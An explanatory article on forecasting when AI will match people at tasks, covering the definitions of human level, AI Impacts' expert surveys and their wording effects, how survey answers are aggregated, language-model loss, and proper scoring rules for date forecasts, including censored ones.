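# Forecasting when AI matches people at a task: expert track records, model loss and other signals

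## What does it mean for AI to reach human level at a task?

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will do some piece of human work as well as the people who do it now. The work may be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as every job in the economy. A common reason for wanting such forecasts is that public policy needs time to adapt to changes, so they must be foreseen (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The paper's survey asked machine-learning researchers to predict when AI would first achieve each of 32 described tasks, or "milestones".

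"Human level" can refer to at least four different events. Test parity comes when a system scores as well as people on a fixed set of examples. Feasibility comes when a laboratory could build a system that does the task itself, on whatever material comes up in the work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. Cost advantage comes when the machine's work is cheaper than a person's work of the same quality. Adoption comes when employers switch from people to the machine.

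If a forecaster is thinking of feasibility and a reader of adoption, they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. To avoid this, the surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The definition covers cost as well as feasibility, but doesn't depend on whether employers use the machines.

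### One task, four dates: transcribing speech

Speech transcription shows how far apart the four events can fall. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had a slightly lower error rate than professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls. On Switchboard, where strangers discuss an assigned topic, the system's error rate was 5.8% and the professionals' was 5.9%. On CallHome, where friends and relatives chat freely, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

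Earlier papers had widely cited a human error rate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication". They got their own figure by including the test recordings in a weekly batch that a commercial vendor was already transcribing for Microsoft, with one person typing and a second correcting. On a different set of calls, earlier researchers had found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. So the system had matched professionals doing routine work, which is a lower standard than the best people can do. Within months, IBM researchers had measured human error again. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but "not achieved yet", and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". The date of test parity is therefore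 disputed in this case, even though test parity is the easiest of the four events to observe.

Evidence of feasibility came later. The Microsoft system combined many models tuned to telephone conversation, but professional transcribers also handle meetings, broadcasts and poor phone connections. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper, a general system that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. On 25 recordings of various kinds, the error rates of four human transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and that of a service that gave its transcribers computer assistance was 1.15 points lower. Yet on Switchboard, a test Whisper had not been tuned for, its error rate was 13.8%, more than double what Microsoft had reported six years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the two teams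 scored errors differently.

The same paper also shows that two models with equal scores on one test can perform very differently on others. Whisper and an older model, wav2vec 2.0, both had an error rate of 2.7% on a standard set of clean read speech, but across thirteen other sets of recordings Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. Whisper's release shows that such a system was feasible by 2022 at the latest, but there is no record of whether a lab could have built one in 2019 if it had tried.

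Prices changed on a separate timeline. Stabley (2019), in *New Machine Transcription Option from Rev*, told Duke University staff about machine transcripts at eight to ten cents a minute, three years before Whisper. OpenAI opened Whisper to paying customers in March 2023 at 36 cents per hour of audio, according to Willison's blog post *OpenAI*. That is 0.6 cents a minute, the rate that OpenAI's *Whisper* page lists. A human transcript from the transcription company Rev cost $1.99 a minute in November 2026, according to Rev's *Pricing* page, about 330 times Whisper's price.

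The ratio overstates the saving wherever somebody has to check the machine's work, since checking means listening to the recording again. Rev's cheapest paid plan works out at about 0.6 cents per machine-transcribed minute for a customer who uses the whole allowance. Rev also still sells human transcription at $1.99 a minute, which suggests that some buyers do not see the two as equivalent.

Adoption fits the other dates worst. Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' dictation into written reports. In an old edition of *Medical Transcriptionists*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put their number at 95,100 in 2010 and projected 6% growth over the following decade. The Bureau counted 54,070 in May 2016 and gives 42,000 for 2025, with a further fall of only 4% projected by 2035. The 2016 count leaves out the self-employed, so it is not fully comparable with the other figures, and the numbers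 alone do not establish why the jobs disappeared. But the steepest fall seems to have come before any system had matched people on Switchboard. In the jobs that remain, software now typically prepares a first draft, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects the draft.

The same technology has so far displaced hardly anyone in the courts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* lists 17,700 jobs in 2024 and projects the same number for 2034. Law is part of the reason. California forbade electronic recording of most hearings until August 2026, when the state's Supreme Court ruled that courts must allow it if no certified reporter is available (CalMatters, *No court reporter?*, 2026). In December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court held that state law does not require certified reporters to prepare deposition transcripts, which ABA Journal's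 *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) described as an opening for AI.

Caution also affects how organisations use AI. Ireland's Courts Service tested an AI transcriber on recordings from courthouses across the country and found a word error rate of 2.2%. It then moved the system to a small pilot in which only judges and staff may use it, as a search aid, and must check its output against the audio. A spokesman told TheStory.ie that the service did not intend the system to replace outside transcribers (*Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system*, 2026).

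Medical imaging shows similar gaps, but for different reasons. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Such tools can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate on scans from hospitals outside their training data, which delays feasibility. American malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, which delays adoption even where the software works.

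### A date as a curve

Even after forecasters settle which event they are dating, a single year is a poor answer because it hides how unsure they are. They usually give a curve instead, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, which gives three points on the curve.

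Suppose a forecaster gives 2028, 2032 and 2045 as the years by which AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching human level at some task. Unlike the 2032 date alone, these three dates show how the forecaster spreads the probability over time: 40% between 2028 and 2032, another 40% over the next thirteen years, and 10% on the task remaining undone after 2045. Such forecasts typically have a long right tail, since there are more ways for a project to run late than early. If 2032 passes without success, the forecaster should then put the chance of success by 2045 at 80%, which is the 40% originally assigned to the years between those dates divided by the 50% that remains.

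The 50% point is the median, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it. One early or late arrival does not prove the forecast wrong. Forecasts differ a good deal in how quickly the probability rises. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at the institute gave a 10% chance that AI could carry a finished article from a Google document to two websites unaided by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028, about a year and a half later. In the survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, the pooled forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027 and 50% only in 2047.

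### Proxy measures, and how to count surprise in bits

Some forecasters prefer to predict the date from a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want to forecast. For example, a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) can stand in for usefulness at work. The risk is that AI may reach human level on the proxy before it is as useful as people at the work itself. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval out of realistic tasks from many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. By February 2026, its GPT-5.2 model had matched industry professionals on GDPval, but Epoch AI observed that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks need clean, self-contained tasks that a computer can mark quickly, and most jobs contain few such tasks.

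A language model's loss is a more basic proxy. Given a stretch of text, the model forecasts what comes next by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss measures how badly those forecasts do on real text, and three quantities from information theory describe what it consists of.

If a model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, the surprise is −log₂ q bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 0 bits for a probability of one. As an example, a phrase might be followed in real text by A three times in four and by B once in four, while a model gives each a probability of one half.

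| Next token | Share in real text | Surprise for a perfect forecaster | Model's probability | Surprise for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.415 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| B | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Average | | 0.811 bits | | 1 bit |

The averages weight each row by its share in real text. A perfect forecaster, who knows the true shares p, still faces an average surprise of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits, because the text really does vary. This is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, and no model can get below it on average. The model's own average, 1 bit, is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q. The difference between them, 0.189 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which one can also compute directly as Σ p log₂(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. In short:

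cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence, or here 1 = 0.811 + 0.189.

If training moves the model to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the cross-entropy falls to 0.820 bits and the KL divergence to only 0.009 bits. If training overshoots to 0.99 and 0.01, the cross-entropy rises to 1.67 bits, well above its value before training. B still occurs a quarter of the time, and the overconfident model's loss is 6.6 bits each time it does. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead of base 2 and report the result in nats; 0.811 bits is 0.562 nats.

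The toy example supplies the true shares, but nobody knows them for real language. Researchers can still measure the cross-entropy by running the model over text it has not seen and averaging the surprise. They then have to estimate how much of that figure is unavoidable entropy and how much is the model's own error, using methods such as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to the size of a model and its training.

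### Two routes to a date

Forecasters can ask people for their judgment or extrapolate a measurement. The Epoch AI researcher did both in a single article. To forecast when AI could rebuild a complicated interactive website, the researcher used the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has been growing. There was no clear trend for writing a good newsletter article, so the researcher relied on what the article calls "vibes-based forecasting".

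Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation each have a known weakness. Grace, Stewart and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The 2017 survey cites a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, though it also notes that the average of many people's guesses tends to be more accurate than a random individual's. Extrapolation can draw on the regularity of technical progress, which has been impressive over the long run in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy. But a trend line only predicts when the proxy will reach some level. Someone still has to show that the task becomes possible at that level, and transcription shows how loose that connection can be.

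Both routes must produce calibrated probabilities, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. Of the events to which a method gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. For forecasts of dates, about a tenth of milestones should arrive by their 10% dates and about half by their 50% dates. The toy language model is not calibrated, because it gave A a probability of 50% and A came up 75% of the time. A proxy counts as a calibrated signal if someone can convert its readings into calibrated probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because a forecaster could achieve it by giving every milestone the same average chance, without indicating which milestone will come first. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasts that distinguish early milestones from late ones.

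## How are expert forecasts collected, and how much does the wording matter?

Most of the evidence about AI researchers' expectations comes from one series of questionnaires, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions so that the rounds are comparable. A different team, which shared two members with hers, asked researchers similar questions in 2019.

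The survey organisers write to every author they can reach who has recently published at leading AI research venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They wrote to around 20,000 people and offered $50 for a completed survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

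| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence as 2059, which moved by a year when the team later corrected its code and data. The 2019 survey fits between the first two rows. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. A fifth of them replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts, which put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

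The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the report only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast moved later. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The 2023 forecast was 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

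Besides the two general questions, each round includes a list of specific milestones, which Grace and her colleagues had extended from 32 to 39 by 2023. Each respondent forecasts only some of these. In 2023 the number was four, which gave about 250 forecasts per task, while some tasks in 2016 had as few as 24. The milestones include folding laundry, wiring a new house (which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away) and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years).

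### A stricter definition that hardly moved the date

Earlier surveys used easier definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task and added the condition on cost. They noted that the easier definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

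The 2019 survey allows a rough check. Zhang and her colleagues asked their main sample when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than doing every task, but the forecast was 2060, two years later than the 2058 they calculated from the 2016 responses by the same method. They also asked 2016 participants again, using the original, stricter definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the pooled forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers in general may have come to expect a later date by 2019, and the easier definition may have hidden the change. But 49 people are too few to tell, and the shift in their forecast was not statistically significant.

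### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Half of the respondents in each survey give the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts calls this the "fixed-probabilities" form. The other half get the "fixed-years" form, in which they give the probability that the event will happen by set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each person sees only one form throughout the survey.

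The two questions are logically equivalent because both ask for three points on the same curve. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of success within 20 years should answer "20 years" on one form and "50%" on the other.

In practice the fixed-years form produces much later forecasts. The raw answers on high-level machine intelligence from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates, show this before any curve-fitting:

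| Form | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

People asked to name years for fixed probabilities typically put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those asked to name probabilities for fixed years put it 40 years away. The aggregated forecasts also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 2019, when asking for years gave timelines 57% shorter.

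The difference also appears for nearer, more concrete events. The median respondent to the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. Among people who named the year for a 50% chance themselves, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of one half of the sample, which point to about 2040, with those of the other half, which point to about 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between 2022 and 2023. The shift is harder to attribute to wording, because both rounds used the same mix of forms. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast expected high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

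### Every task, or every occupation

Respondents in every round expected full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, they put high-level machine intelligence at 2061 and full automation at 2138, a gap of 77 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, and full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

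The effect of wording is just as plain in the raw answers from 2023. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years. Among respondents asked about every occupation instead, the median was a 10% chance within 50 years. The organisers randomly assigned different people to the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should not differ so much in their real opinions.

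Grace and her colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap but don't claim to know which is right. One is that only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This difference could explain the gap only if many researchers expect a disruption severe enough to set AI back by decades.

The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before respondents forecast full automation of labour, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an existing occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. They have therefore just been thinking about a hard case when they reach the general question. The category they named most often in 2023 was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own work. Respondents may also picture physical work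 when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forecast adoption instead of feasibility despite the instruction not to.

In the 2016 survey, the word "occupation" seems to have been enough to push dates back, even when the question was about a single job. Respondents educated in Europe expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 80 years, and those educated in North America expected it in 124 years. Yet the sample as a whole expected machines to be better at every task, which must include the tasks of AI research, in 45 years.

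Works that report a headline date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the survey and found seven that reported either headline result. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. Definitions can also be misreported. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as evidence of framing effects, but pairs it with the "most human professions" definition, which the 2023 respondents never saw.

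### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Combining thousands of these responses into a forecast like "50% by 2047" takes three steps.

The first is to draw a full curve for each person. Grace and her colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative probability after t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

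where the shape k and the scale θ are adjustable and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three answers, Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))². Take someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, which is a good fit.

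The second step is to average the curves. For each future year, the team takes everyone's probability that the event has happened by then and computes the mean:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The third is to find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose the sample is the person above and a second who answers 40, 70 and 100 years. At 20 years, the first is at 50% and the second is close to zero, so the average is about 25%. The average reaches 50% a little before year 50, which is not the 50% year for either person.

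Adamczewski tested how much each step matters by redoing the 2023 analysis with alternatives. The choice of curve hardly affected the aggregate forecast. Flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points gave almost the same result as gamma curves. The gamma curves did distort some individual answers, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and so generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Roughly 15% of the fits badly distorted at least one answer, but most were acceptable. Changing the penalty for a poor fit also made hardly any difference to the aggregate.

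Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise caution about the far end of the fitted curves.

The choice between mean and median matters more. Among people who gave a probability of full automation of labour within 20 years, the mean was 12.3% and the median was 2%, because most thought it nearly impossible so soon but a minority gave high probabilities. For dates far in the future, most people are close to certain it will have happened, and a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median. An aggregate built from medians therefore starts lower, rises more steeply and ends higher than one built from means.

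The 50% date lies near the crossing point and changes little with the method of averaging. Using medians, Adamczewski got dates very similar to the published ones for both tasks and occupations, and Zhang and colleagues found that their 50% date hardly depended on the method. The outer parts of the curve depend on it more, so a claim such as "10% by 2027" is more sensitive to the method than "50% by 2047" is.

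Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work. The mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation of labour was about 508,000 years, against a median of 40, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Forecasting researchers sometimes recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean drops only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. The geometric method fails on these surveys because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. Adamczewski estimates that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% counted as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%.

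Pooling tasks and occupations makes a much bigger difference. Since the two questions should have the same answer, Adamczewski gives them equal weight in one forecast, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one for tasks alone. Pooling improves the forecast only if the gap between the two answers is an accident of wording. If respondents took the questions to describe different events, the 2073 date doesn't apply to either event.

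Respondents disagree widely, and no method of aggregation can remove that disagreement. In Adamczewski's pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, with the average falling between the two clusters. The published graphs can make respondents seem to agree more than they do, because the narrow band around the main curve is a confidence interval for the average. It shows how precisely the survey has measured the mean opinion, and it shrinks as more people reply, however much they disagree.

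### Are the answers made up on the spot?

A sceptic could argue that few researchers have a settled view on the year when machines will outdo people at everything, and that they give one because the questionnaire asks. The effects of wording support this. Someone who had already worked out how the probability rises over time would give consistent answers whether asked for the probabilities at three dates or the dates for three probabilities. The 2016 questionnaire took 12 minutes, which left little time to work this out.

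The results are not arbitrary, though. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 six years later. It then moved to 2047 in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Random answers would not have stayed nearly constant for six years and then moved in the same direction on both questions. A weaker version of the objection still fits these facts: researchers may share a general sense of whether AI is close or far and improvise the number. The specific milestones give this some support. Between 2022 and 2023, their 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Most of the milestones were less than ten years away and had less room to move, but the difference is still large.

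Another problem is that the people who reply may not be typical, and AI Impacts has put much of its effort into addressing this. The *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* review lists it as a known weakness of expert surveys, since researchers who are optimistic about the field may be keener to take part. AI Impacts keeps its invitations deliberately vague; the 2023 one described the subject as "the future of AI progress". In 2016 Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 399 researchers who had not replied with those who had, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were somewhat less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities.

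The 2023 checks showed larger imbalances. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, though they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, not the later one we would expect if enthusiasts had skewed the result.

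Selective quitting cannot have biased the results much either. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. People skipped the question about automating AI researchers most often, but 90% still answered it.

These checks cover only characteristics that the organisers could look up, which do not include researchers' opinions about the future. About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not reply. AI Impacts points out that this is normal for a survey of its size, and that a similar survey by another group got a response rate of 4%, but the views of the people who did not reply are still unknown. Even a perfectly representative sample would not answer the sceptic, because the researchers in it could improvise their answers just as easily.

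AI Impacts tested its survey questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, so it has some evidence that people understand them. It also argues that governments rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to regulate or to wait, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That argument supports asking researchers but doesn't justify trusting the exact years they give, and AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates. It also concedes that respondents disagree so widely that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate, though their combined forecast could still be good.

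## How can a forecast date be scored before every date has arrived?

Nobody can yet say whether the 2016 forecast of high-level machine intelligence in 2061 is right. But the same survey covered 32 narrower milestones, and Grace and colleagues noted that respondents expected many of them within ten years, soon enough to test the forecasters' reliability. The test needs a rule for turning a probability and an outcome into a score, and a way to treat milestones that are still pending.

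### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule in common use is the Brier score. If a forecaster gave an event probability p, the score is

Brier = (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The scorer averages over all the questions, and lower is better.

The squaring is there to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The penalty to expect is

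q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q. If the error were not squared, someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as "strictly proper" if the honest report has a better expected score than any other.

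The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, which is the same "surprise" that makes up a language model's loss. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have almost equal Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9 nats, and the logarithmic score of a 0% forecast is infinite.

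Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The mix of questions can also affect the ranking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but modest skill on the coin tosses gets about 0.10, and so looks better because lower scores are better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

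Both formulas take a single probability, whereas a forecast of a date is a whole curve. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the curve. If F(s) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time s, and it actually happens at time t, then

CRPS = ∫₀^∞ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds,

where 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. At each moment s, the quantity inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by now?" The CRPS adds these up over all dates, and the result is in years. Take a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the next ten years, for an event that happens in year four. The score is 0.21 for the years before the event plus 0.72 for the years after it, or 0.93 years. Someone who had named year five with complete certainty would score exactly 1.

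### Drawing a calibration curve

A score combines several qualities of a forecast, so forecasters also draw a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. They usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate the share of events in each bin that happened. Each bin gives one point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points above it mean events happened more often than the forecaster expected.

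The choice of bins is arbitrary and can greatly change the curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different shapes. They propose using isotonic regression instead, which starts with a separate bin for each distinct forecast value. It merges neighbouring bins wherever the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecast rises.

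No method of binning can make up for a shortage of events. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) had seven milestones at the 50% mark and one at 90%. Even if the seven were independent and the forecasts perfectly calibrated, there would be a 45% chance that at most two or at least five of them happened, which would put the point at least 20 percentage points off the diagonal.

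A poor forecaster can also have a good calibration curve. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred will. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster's curve is worse, because one in five of the favourites won and the forecast implied one in ten. The better-informed forecaster still has the better (lower) Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

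### What to do about "not yet"

A forecast of a date is censored if the event has not happened when the scoring takes place. All the scorer knows is that the date lies somewhere after the cut-off. Censoring is common in this field: the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament in 2022, had known outcomes for only 38 of its 172 questions when it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

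Scoring forecasters only on the milestones that have already happened makes their predicted dates look too late. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts the 50% date for every milestone ten years away. After five years, some milestones will have arrived, all before their 50% dates. The later milestones that would balance them are still pending, so the score leaves them out.

Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasts that are too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) showed this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, using a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually break down. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another had the same information but always predicted failure too early. After four months, 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the too-early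 forecaster had the better (lower) average CRPS, 0.237 months against 0.315.

The remedy is to score every question at one common date, whether or not the event has happened. Each curve gives a probability that the event will have happened by the cut-off τ, each milestone gives a yes or a no, and the Brier score does the rest. To use the whole curve up to the cut-off, the scorer can stop the CRPS integral there:

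CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds.

This version ranked the best forecaster first when the cut-offs were 6 and 12 months. It also works for someone who thinks the event may never happen, because the curve doesn't have to reach 100%.

Small changes to the formula can stop the score from being proper. The survival-CRPS, a censored version, applies the full CRPS, including the years after the cut-off, to events that have happened, but stops at the cut-off for those that have not. A forecaster can then improve the expected score by claiming that anything still pending at the cut-off will happen immediately afterwards. Its inventors presented it as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) found that it was not. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, it also ranked the too-early forecaster first.

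The other sound approach is a likelihood that counts "not yet" as information. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give it as

cost = −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t,

cost = −ln(1 − F(c)) if it was still pending at time c,

where f is the slope of the forecast curve. A forecaster who gave a pending event a 20% chance of happening by now pays 0.22 nats, and one who gave it 80% pays 1.61. Each forecast can have its own cut-off, so a scorer could pool survey rounds from different years. The method assumes that the time of scoring has nothing to do with the time of the event, which would be false if someone decided to score a survey because a breakthrough had just occurred. It also needs the date on which each milestone became feasible, and the transcription case shows how hard that can be to establish. Scoring at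 a common date needs only a yes or a no.

The choice of a common cut-off date can still affect the ranking. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who always predicted too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when the cut-off was 6 months, but lost when it was 12. A scorer who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can therefore sometimes determine who wins.

### Two milestones from 2016

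Levermore judged the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. "Feasible" meant that a leading lab could build the system in under a year, so he counted any milestone achieved by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier and scored the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey.

For writing simple Python code, the median respondents gave a 10% chance at 3 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20. They gave no probability for 5.5 years, so the scorer has to supply one. Levermore rounded down to the probability at the previous date they gave, which is 10%. A straight line between the points at 3 and 10 years gives 10% + 40% × 2.5/7, or about 24%. For beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, the median respondents gave the same three probabilities at 2, 4 and 6 years. Rounding down gives 50%, and a straight line gives 50% + 40% × 1.5/2 = 80%. Levermore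 judged that AI had reached the Python milestone but not the Angry Birds one.

| Milestone | Outcome | Method | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Happened | Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Python code | Happened | Interpolating | 24% | 0.57 | 1.41 |
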